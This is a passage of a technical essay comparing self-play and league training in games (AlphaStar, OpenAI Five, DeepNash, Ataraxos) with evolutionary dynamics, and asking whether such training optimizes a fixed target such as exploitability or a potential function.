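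The theorems also cover mostly very simple games. According to *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), this line of work has concentrated on one-shot games, in which an action earns a payoff but doesn't change the situation the players are in. Nearly every action in StarCraft II changes the situation, so the replicator equation is an analogy for how AlphaStar learns rather than a proven description of it.

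### Point by point

| | Selection in nature | Plain self-play | A league such as AlphaStar's |
|---|---|---|---|
| What plays the part of frequency | A type's share of the population | Nothing, since there is only one opponent | The chance of drawing an opponent |
| What sets it | Births and deaths | The designer's choice of method | A matchmaking rule |
| Old types | Usually lost | Overwritten | Kept as frozen copies |
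| Where newcomers start | Close to an existing type | At the current agent | At a current agent or an early network |
| How change happens | Some types leave more offspring | Updates to one network | Updates to several networks |
| Effect of one rare, strong type | Small until it spreads | None | Can be large at once |

Plain self-play has no frequencies that could vary, because the current agent is the whole population and the next version replaces it completely. The analogy is instead with adaptive dynamics, in which fitness depends on which type is established. This analogy is close, and in symmetric zero-sum games it is nearly exact. It holds even though one network plays both sides, because residents in adaptive dynamics also play against their own kind.

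A league has something like frequencies, but each policy can have its own set of them. In the replicator equation, everyone meets opponents at random from the same population. Zhang and colleagues describe self-play methods with a matrix in which each row gives one policy's chances of training against each of the others. Random meeting would make all the rows alike. In AlphaStar's league the rows differ, because main exploiters train only against main agents while league exploiters face past players of every kind. Bacteria on an agar plate also meet different mixtures of opponents, but they meet whichever bacteria grow next to them, with no rule selecting the most useful opponents to train against.

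OpenAI Five's pool of past versions comes surprisingly close to the biological model. Because $p_i$ was proportional to $e^{q_i}$ and $q_i$ fell on average by $\eta w_i/N$ per pool game, small steps give

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}\,p_i\,(\bar w - w_i)$$

with $w_i$ the current agent's win rate against version $i$ and $\bar w$ its average win rate over the pool. It is the replicator equation again. A past version's share grew if it beat the current agent more often than the pool did on average. But its "fitness" came from games against one agent outside the pool, not from games against the other members, and a new version entered with the highest score in the pool instead of starting out rare.

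### Rare opponents that count heavily

Prioritized sampling, AlphaStar's rule for favoring the opponents an agent loses to, departs furthest from selection. In the earlier example of an agent with 99 easy opponents and one exploiter, the exploiter appears in 1% of the agent's games with equal sampling and in 77% with squared weights.

Suppose a change to the agent would raise its win rate against the exploiter from 10% to 20% but lower it by one percentage point against everybody else. With equal sampling, the change lowers the agent's average win rate by about 0.9 points, so training selects against it. With prioritized sampling, it raises the average by about 7.4 points, so training strongly favors it. In a population whose members meet at random, individuals with this defense would leave fewer offspring than those without it until exploiters made up more than one eleventh of the population.

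Prioritized sampling reaches the same result as selection, only sooner, when an exploiter beats most of the population, because that exploiter would spread anyway. But exploiters are usually specialists, and for them the two processes can differ. The adversary that beats KataGo, for example, loses to human amateurs. If we treat all these match results as certain, the adversary would spread in a population of amateurs and copies of KataGo only if KataGo made up more than half. A league training KataGo would keep matching it against the adversary, however badly the adversary did against everyone else.

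The weights also don't depend on their earlier values. If the agent's win rate against an old opponent drops from 99% to 10%, that opponent's squared weight jumps from 0.0001 to 0.81 as soon as the estimated win rate reflects the drop. In nature, a rare type has to grow back from its few survivors, and an extinct one can't grow back.

A league resembles frequency-dependent selection in that an agent's success depends on which opponents are present and how often it meets them. But in frequency-dependent selection, success also determines how common each type becomes. In a league, the designers set this with a rule chosen to produce robust agents.

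### Frozen opponents and fresh starts

Dormant seeds and eggs can bring old types back in nature, but their descendants go on evolving, whereas a frozen opponent never adapts to the agent that has learned to beat it. Frozen opponents are therefore a dependable test of whether the agent has forgotten something, though a large stock of them doesn't guarantee stable training. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues solve a case in which the agent takes small gradient steps against all its past versions, weighted equally. In a disc game without an edge, the agent spirals outward, and its distance from the center eventually grows about 500-fold per lap. The average of its past positions lags behind it, and responding to a lagging opponent pushes the agent outward as well as around. The convergence result for fictitious play doesn't apply here, because it assumes full best responses rather than small steps.

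Resets have no close counterpart in ordinary mutation and are more like the arrival of a species from another continent. A mutant resembles its parent, so the test in adaptive dynamics is only whether a nearby strategy can do better. AlphaStar's main exploiters were reset to the imitation network and could arrive at strategies far from those of the main agents. The difference matters in the game with the score $(v-w)-(v-w)^3$, where small steps always lead upward, but an agent that has climbed to 3 loses immediately to an exploiter that starts from 0.

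In a different parallel, Garrido-Merchán reads an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) as a pool of policies that no new policy can invade, which he says is exactly what a league is meant to achieve. In a symmetric zero-sum game, however, a mixed pool can't be an ESS because, as in rock-paper-scissors, each member of an equilibrium mixture ties both with the mixture and with itself. Only a single policy that beats every rival could qualify. A mixed league can achieve at most a Nash equilibrium.

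### Two roles, and tasks instead of rivals

A game can end very differently when two networks play each other than when one plays itself. *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) shows that players who learn gradually and forget nothing each follow their own replicator equation, as if each were a separate population. In hawk-dove with the earlier numbers, if the first player chooses hawk with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, hawk earns 0.2 more than dove for the first player and 0.2 less for the second. The first player then chooses hawk more and more often and the second less and less, until the first always plays hawk and the second always plays dove. A single population that started with 60% hawks would instead return to 50%.

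Hide-and-seek has two roles by design. Hiders never play against other hiders, so apart from teamwork, a hiding strategy does no better or worse for being common. It loses its value when seekers learn to counter it. This is closer to coevolution, as between hosts and parasites, than to frequency dependence among the types of one species. But unlike hosts and parasites, which don't share genes, OpenAI's hiders and seekers shared a network, so an update that improved seeking could also alter hiding. The two sexes of one species may be a better comparison, because they have different roles but share most of their genes.

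The replicator equation does little to explain the stages of hide-and-seek because it can't introduce a strategy, such as ramp use, that was missing at the start. Adaptive dynamics can introduce one if a series of small improvements leads to it. For autocurricula of this kind, the part of the analogy that holds is that each side's adaptation changes which strategies are worthwhile for the other.

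When language models write their own puzzles, the solver isn't directly under frequency-dependent selection, because its reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on how any rival answers. The puzzle-writer, or proposer, corresponds to the environment in the model of Skoulakis and colleagues, where a population can play both against itself and against a changing environment, but the environment never plays against itself.

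If the proposer writes one kind of puzzle very often, the solver gets more practice at it and succeeds more often. Once the success rate is above about a quarter, further success makes that kind less rewarding to write, so rarer kinds gain an advantage, as rarer colors do in the snails. The effect is reversed for puzzles that the solver still almost always fails. Practice raises its success rate toward a quarter, so being common makes these puzzles more rewarding to write, just as being common protects the poisonous insects.

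## Whether a fixed target can be recovered

The cycles in the disc game suggest an argument that training by competition isn't optimization of one fixed target:

1. Each update raises the agent's expected score against its present opponents.
2. The updates also change those opponents.
3. In a non-transitive game, there need not be any function of the agent alone that rises throughout such training.
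4. So such training is not, in general, optimization of one fixed target.

The words "need not" and "in general" make the conclusion weaker than it may look. Some training in non-transitive games does have a fixed target. Showing that a particular run has none would require showing that its path keeps returning to where it has been, as the disc-game agent's path does once it circles at the edge.

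### Whether updates win and opponents change

The claim that each update raises the score holds only on average and for small steps. In AlphaZero it holds only indirectly, because the updates fit predictions instead of raising a win rate. These objections are minor, since the predictions also come from games against the current version. A more serious objection is that an agent can improve without doing better against its old version. In the disc game, agents in the same direction from the center tie, so an update that moves an agent straight toward the center produces a version that ties with the old one but is harder for all other agents to beat. The argument doesn't cover a method that makes only updates like this.

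An agent has a fixed target when its opponents are frozen. The adversary that beat KataGo trained against a frozen copy, so its win rate against that copy was a fixed target. In other cases, how much the opponents change is a matter of degree. If an agent trains against 1,000 past versions with equal weights, adding one more hardly changes the mixture. But the mixture still changes, and in the disc game, an agent that took small steps against all its past versions still spiraled outward.

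The third premise rests on the disc game itself. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, which may be wrong in a non-transitive game.

### "Win" and "leave more descendants"

The target was arguably fixed all along because the rules of the game never changed. The condition for winning StarCraft II, for example, was the same throughout AlphaStar's training.

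The payoff rule in self-play is fixed, but so is the corresponding rule in nature, where a type spreads if its members leave more descendants than the others do. Neither rule gives a number for an agent or organism alone, because the score $\phi(v,w)$ depends on an opponent and the growth rate $\rho(X,E)$ depends on an environment. Anyone who counts "win" as the single target of self-play must therefore also count "leave more descendants" as the single target of evolution, even for the hawk-dove population whose average payoff halves and the rock-paper-scissors population that cycles.

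One can accept both without contradiction. But a target of this kind doesn't rank the agents. In the disc game, the agent at step 48 beats the version from step 47 but loses to the first version, so the target "win" doesn't determine whether the agent has improved since the start.

People choose the payoff rule, whereas nobody decided that organisms should reproduce. Samuel could have reversed a sign and got a program that played give-away checkers. This difference matters when asking what a system is for or whether it does its job, but it doesn't affect whether training raises some function of the agent.

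One way to recover a fixed target is to score each agent by its average result against a fixed set of opponents, since that average depends only on the agent. But Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that finding out which opponents an agent will meet may take too many resources, and that there may be no settled answer. Training may also fail to raise the average. In the disc game, the average is zero for every agent when all opponents are weighted equally.

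### The worst opponent as a standard

The usual way around the choice of opponents is to judge an agent by the worst one it could meet. Rudolph and colleagues define the exploitability of a pair of policies, $\pi_1$ for the first player and $\pi_2$ for the second, as

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')}{2}$$

where $J$ is the first player's expected score. This is what an ideal opponent would win on average if it played each role half the time. It is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game with the same agent $x$ in both roles, it is simply the most that any opponent can score against $x$.

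In a disc of radius $R$, $x$ does worst against the agent at the edge a quarter turn clockwise from it, and loses by the product of their distances from the center:

$$\min_w \phi(x,w) = -R\,\lVert x\rVert$$

The exploitability of $x$ is $R\lVert x\rVert$, which is zero at the center and $R^2$ at the edge. A given agent's exploitability never changes, because it depends only on that agent. It therefore ranks every agent in this game, which average scores fail to do, and training that lowers exploitability has a fixed target.

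Plain self-play with finite steps raises it instead. Suppose we add a pull toward the center, so that with a step size of 0.1 and a pull of strength $c$, each update adds $0.1(x_2-cx_1,\,-x_1-cx_2)$ to the agent's position. With $R=2$ and a start at $(1,0)$, exploitability changes like this:

| Strength of the pull | At the start | After 10 steps | After 63 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.74 |
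| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.74 | 0.004 |

In all three rows, each new version beats the previous one by the same margin relative to its distance from the center, because the pull acts only along the direction in which agents tie. Training with a pull still has a fixed target, even though the game is purely cyclic, the opponent changes at each update and every update wins. The qualifier "in general" is therefore necessary to the argument.

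The pull, $c$, must also be strong enough for the step size, because exploitability falls only if the step size is below $2c/(1+c^2)$. A pull of 0.1 allows steps of up to about 0.2, and a pull of 0.01 allows steps of up to about 0.02.

### DeepNash

Training an agent to lower its exploitability would be more direct, but measuring exploitability means finding a best response, which is a training problem in itself. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) train a second network alongside the agent to supply approximate best responses. It takes the agent's current strategy as input, so it doesn't have to relearn its reply whenever the agent changes. They found that this method did better than earlier ones on a range of games with continuous choices, such as how much of a resource to spend.

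Best responses are infeasible to compute in Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, giving about $10^{66}$ possible combined arrangements, and sees an enemy piece's rank only when it fights. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained its program DeepNash without computing exploitability, by changing the game so that ordinary learning would converge.

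Their method, regularized Nash dynamics, repeats three steps. The first is to change the rewards. Each player has a reference policy $\pi_{\text{reg}}$, and a player who takes action $a$ loses

$$\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)}$$

from its reward, while the opponent gains the same amount. An action that the player now chooses more often than the reference policy does becomes less rewarding, and one that it chooses less often becomes more rewarding. The changed game is still zero-sum. In the second step, both players learn by the replicator equation in the changed game, which has a single resting point that they are certain to approach. In the third, this resting point becomes the new reference policy, and the procedure starts again.

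Perolat and colleagues illustrate it with matching pennies, where both players begin by showing heads 99.9% of the time and $\eta$ is 0.2. They give the result of the first round, and solving the same equations again gives the next two:

| | Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% | 0.63 |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% | 0.14 |
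| After round 3 | 48% | 50% | 0.02 |

Plain replicator learning from the same start would have circled forever.

The proof of convergence uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every moment until the system comes to rest. Here it measures how far the players are from the current round's resting point. That point changes every round, so no single Lyapunov function falls throughout training. Exploitability needn't fall at every moment either. If we run a similar procedure in the disc game, with a pull of 0.5 toward a reference policy at $(1,0)$ and very small steps, exploitability falls from 2 to about 0.71 and then rises to 0.89 in the first round. But it keeps falling from one round to the next. Closeness to equilibrium therefore counts as a fixed target, because the definition requires only that training tends to raise the function.

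The proof covers exact learning in small games, but DeepNash used a neural network, stopped each round after a set number of updates, and afterwards removed improbable actions because some were blunders. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform with many of the strongest Stratego players, and reached third place in the rankings. These results are good evidence of strength, but nobody knows how exploitable DeepNash was.

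### Simpler methods

Many researchers believed that plain policy gradient methods couldn't work in games with hidden information. In chess, one can in principle judge a move by the value of the position it leads to under perfect play. In Stratego, the value of attacking an unknown piece depends on how often the opponent bluffs, and the best amount of bluffing depends on how often others attack, which makes cycles likely.

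Rudolph and colleagues suspected that policy gradient methods had mostly failed for lack of good settings. They started from a method called magnetic mirror descent, which in its basic form chooses the next policy in a given situation by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the estimated value of action $A$, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\rho$ is a reference policy, such as one that chooses at random. The first term favors actions that score well now, the second pulls the policy toward the reference, and the third keeps it from moving far in one update. Standard policy gradient methods such as PPO have parts with much the same three effects.

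To test this, the researchers wrote software that computes exploitability exactly in five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games are small compared with Stratego but have millions of distinct situations. Over 7,000 training runs, they compared three generic policy gradient methods with four specialized ones, among them a form of fictitious play, the response-oracle method and DeepNash's algorithm. None of the specialized methods outperformed the generic ones. DeepNash's algorithm and fictitious play came close to or matched them in some cases but usually did worse.

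Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that their results are conclusive. Four of the five games are fairly similar, they tested only the original versions of fictitious play and response oracles, and every run stopped at 10 million steps. They also did the tuning themselves, knowing which result they expected, though they published all the runs. Their comparison is still much better evidence than most, because earlier studies often relied on matches between agents, which can leave it unclear which agents are stronger in a non-transitive game.

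If generic methods can reach low exploitability, the pull in the disc game may matter in practice. Developers often reward a policy for staying somewhat random to keep it exploring, and this reward may also keep self-play from cycling.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built their Stratego program Ataraxos on this idea (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). Early in training they used large updates and a strong pull toward random play, and later they reduced both together. They say that keeping the two in proportion damps the cycling, as the limit on step size does in the disc game. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became too predictable to learn much more and was often easy to exploit.

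Ataraxos won 15, drew four and lost one of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won the most Dutch titles and shares the record for world championships. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Training took one week on 16 processors, plus four days for a network that predicts hidden pieces, and cost a few thousand dollars. The researchers estimate that the self-play training used about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash needed.

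In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove that one policy gradient method approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that some policy reached during training comes close, but not necessarily the last one. The equilibrium is that of the regularized game, so a constant pull leaves the policy somewhat off the equilibrium of the original game. This is why DeepNash moves its reference policy and Ataraxos weakens its pull.

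The exploitability objection therefore holds for methods that approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, because they have a fixed target however the opponents change during training. This doesn't show that all self-play has one. In the disc game, a function that could serve as a target exists for plain self-play too, but training moves away from its best value. Nobody can compute exploitability in large games, so one can't check directly which kind of training took place. Niemeijer found no weakness in 20 games, which is some evidence against one, but KataGo's weakness also went unnoticed until researchers trained a program to look for it.

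### Nearly transitive games

Another objection is that cycles, which would otherwise be a problem, do not matter much among strong agents. According to the spinning-top hypothesis, the variety of styles shrinks as play approaches perfection. If the best agents differ almost only in skill, then skill is the fixed target and self-play moves agents toward it.

The objection may well hold for long stretches of training. AlphaStar's main agents formed hardly any clear loops among themselves, so a rating would describe fairly well what their training increased. The objection limits how often the argument matters but doesn't refute it, because the argument concerns non-transitive games.

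However, self-play can end in a cycle even when a game is almost transitive. Suppose each agent has a skill between 0 and 10 and a style, which is a point in the disc of radius 2. Its score against an opponent is the difference in their skills plus a tenth of the disc-game score of their styles. Skill can therefore change the score by up to 10, but style by at most 0.4. While the agent is still gaining skill, later versions easily beat much earlier ones, and a rating predicts nearly every result. Once the agent reaches a skill of 10, only its style can change, and plain self-play keeps moving it in circles.

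The outcome would differ if the game also had one best style. A rating with a rounded peak acts like the pull toward the center, and the agent settles if its steps are small enough. Whether it settles at the top therefore depends on whether enough difference in strength remains there to outweigh the cyclic part. A high overall share of transitive results doesn't show how much difference remains at the top.

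KataGo and OpenAI Five both matched the best humans but were still far from perfect play, so being the best player so far is weak evidence of having reached the narrow part of the spinning top.

### Choosing agents by outside tests

Developers usually test saved agents, compare settings, and drop methods that don't work, rather than simply releasing the last agent that training produces. If the tests stay the same, the whole process, including the developers' choices, may have a fixed target even when the training updates don't.

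Rudolph and colleagues' experiment clearly optimized a fixed function, exploitability, through its choice of settings. For each game and method, they tried 50 combinations of settings, kept the five with the lowest average exploitability, and trained these again from scratch. The updates themselves did not use exploitability.

Choosing among saved agents is, however, a much weaker force than training. Suppose a developer saves 100 agents whose true scores on a test follow a bell curve. The best of them will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. This gain is useful but depends entirely on training having produced good agents to choose from. By comparison, training updated Ataraxos's move network alone 8.56 million times. A plant breeder who keeps seed from the best rows has a similar influence to the developer's. The breeder may apply the same standard every year, but the plants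 within each row still compete for light.

Many outside tests are also less fixed than they look. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a strategy game with hidden information, trained by plain self-play and rewarded only for winning and losing. The agent came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189-67 and 32-18. These results are independent of the training, but the people on a ladder come and go and learn from their games, so the same rank may reflect a different level of skill two months later.

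Testing against a frozen reference opponent gives a score that depends only on the agent. The Ataraxos team measured progress this way and warned about its limits. Strong Stratego players have to randomize heavily, so the margin between two players can be smaller than their results against a third would suggest. An agent can also improve its score by learning the reference opponent's habits.

Straka and colleagues found that a running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. Recent versions of the network differ only a little, whereas an average of very different networks would be useless. If the latest version is moving back and forth around a good policy, the average will be closer to that policy. But averaging could also help by smoothing out the noise of individual updates, so the result doesn't show that the agent was cycling.

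Outside tests provide a fixed standard. They can show that an agent is stronger than last year's version against the opponents in the test. But the agent learned by playing opponents that were changing too.

### More players, or partly shared interests

Exploitability works as a target partly because two-player zero-sum games, unlike games in general, have equilibria that all share the same value, and a player can guarantee that value with a strategy from any of them.

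Hawk-dove with two separate players lacks this feature. With the earlier numbers, it has three equilibria. In the first, player one always plays hawk and gets 2 while player two always plays dove and gets 0, and in the second these roles are reversed. In the third, both play hawk half the time and each gets 0.5. Martin and Sandholm define exploitability for any number of players as the sum of what each could gain by changing strategy alone. This sum is zero at all three equilibria, so it doesn't determine which one training should reach. If each player plays its part in the equilibrium it likes best, both play hawk and get -1.

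Low exploitability may not be desirable. When both players are doves, each gets 1, but each could gain another 1 by switching to hawk alone, so the exploitability is 2. Moving to the mixed equilibrium lowers exploitability to zero but halves both payoffs.

Reaching an equilibrium is also harder. A learning rule is "uncoupled" if the way a player changes its strategy can depend on its own payoffs and on what everybody is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Most learning from rewards is uncoupled, since an agent sees its own score and not what the others are trying to achieve. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule converges to equilibrium in all games, even among games with only one equilibrium.

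Their proof uses a game with three players who each show heads or tails. Player 1 scores by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 is worth a little more than the other. Player 3 will then mix only if player 1 compensates, say by showing heads 52% of the time. The new equilibrium is therefore 52% heads for player 1 and still 50% for the others. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must leave the players there. But player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled rule must also keep player 1 at 52% in the original game when the others are at 50%, even though player 1 should move back to 50%.

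The same reasoning applies to each player and to any small deviation. Near the equilibrium, then, no player corrects its own deviation while the other two are at 50%. As a result, a small cloud of starting points around the equilibrium doesn't shrink in volume, to a first approximation, as it would have to if all of them were steadily closing in. (The theorem concerns smooth rules that respond only to the players' current strategies.)

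Two-player zero-sum games are an exception because each player's payoffs are the exact opposite of the other's, so players who know their own payoffs also know their opponent's. Equilibria can also be found in other ways. Hart and Mas-Colell's later paper, *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no one randomizes, whenever one exists. This is closer to a search than to steady improvement. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with three or more players, simpler rules can't do this in every game that has such an equilibrium, except for some very small games.

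The barrier seems to remain even if the learners know everything about the game, though in nearly all games it is then computational. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* reported games in which no process converges to the equilibria, but *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* argues that this result depends on a very strict idea of convergence and on games with exact numerical coincidences. In nearly all other games, an almost trivial process works, in which the learners pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. The distance to that equilibrium is then a fixed target. But the learners must first compute an equilibrium, which is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows.

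The same paper proves that progress is also hard to measure. If a process steadily approaches equilibrium in every game and each of its steps is easy to compute, then no easily computed function can track its progress, unless two complexity classes that theorists distinguish turn out to be the same. For general games, a fixed target may therefore exist mathematically but be of no use for training agents.

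A method can still perform well without these guarantees. Sokota and colleagues' method beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against a team of two. Beating those programs does not show that its play is close to an equilibrium.

### Potential games

There is one class of games in which ordinary learning has a fixed target for any number of players. In a potential game, a single function $P$ of everyone's strategies records what each player gains by changing alone:

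$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x) = P(y_i, x_{-i}) - P(x)$$

Here $x$ lists all the strategies, $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, and the left side is the change in that payoff when player $i$ switches to $y_i$ and the others stay as they are. Whenever a player raises its payoff by switching alone, $P$ rises by the same amount. If all players take small steps up the slopes of their own payoffs, together they climb $P$, even if none of them has access to $P$.

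The simplest case is a game in which all players get the same payoff, because the shared payoff is itself the potential. One example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Sokota and colleagues set new records in it with the same techniques. An agent's score with copies of itself is a proper fixed target in such a game, whereas in a zero-sum game that score is always zero.

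Hawk-dove with two players is also a potential game, which is less obvious. With the earlier numbers, $P$ is the probability that the two players choose differently. If they start at 60% and 40% hawk, $P$ is 0.52, and it rises to 1 as one becomes a pure hawk and the other a pure dove. If a single network plays both sides and chooses hawk with probability $h$, then $P=2h(1-h)$, which is highest at one half. Self-play with small steps climbs this function to the top. (Metz and colleagues' test still finds no optimization principle in hawk-dove, because it allows large mutations that jump from one side of the peak to the other.)

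So training can have a fixed target that nobody would have chosen. When a network starts with few hawks, its average payoff falls from nearly 1 to 0.5 as it climbs $P$. Potential games don't guarantee the best outcome even when the players' interests agree. If two partners get 2 points when both choose A, 1 point when both choose B and nothing otherwise, a pair that has settled on B will stay there, because neither gains by switching alone.

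Potential games are also rare. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues describe them as one of the narrow classes in which learning matches optimization exactly, whereas most games combine a potential part with a part that makes learners circulate. Among symmetric zero-sum games, the potential games are exactly the transitive ones. If a potential $P$ exists, each player's payoff differs from it only by an amount that depends on the other player's strategy. Since the two payoffs add up to zero, $P$ must be a sum of one term for each player, so the score is the difference between the two players' ratings.

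### What the argument covers

The argument applies only where the opponents, or whatever else sets an agent's tasks, adapt to the agent. In much of machine learning the tasks do not adapt, as when a classifier is trained on a fixed collection of labeled pictures. Cycles in self-play are no reason to avoid describing such training as optimization.

The argument alone also doesn't show what a trained agent comes to want, if it wants anything. An agent trained on a moving objective can still have a steady goal. In Dota 2, for example, destroying the enemy's main building wins the game against every opponent, so a network could come to pursue this consistently even though the best way of doing it kept changing. Training on a fixed objective can produce a set of habits, or a checkers player that pursues captures instead of wins.
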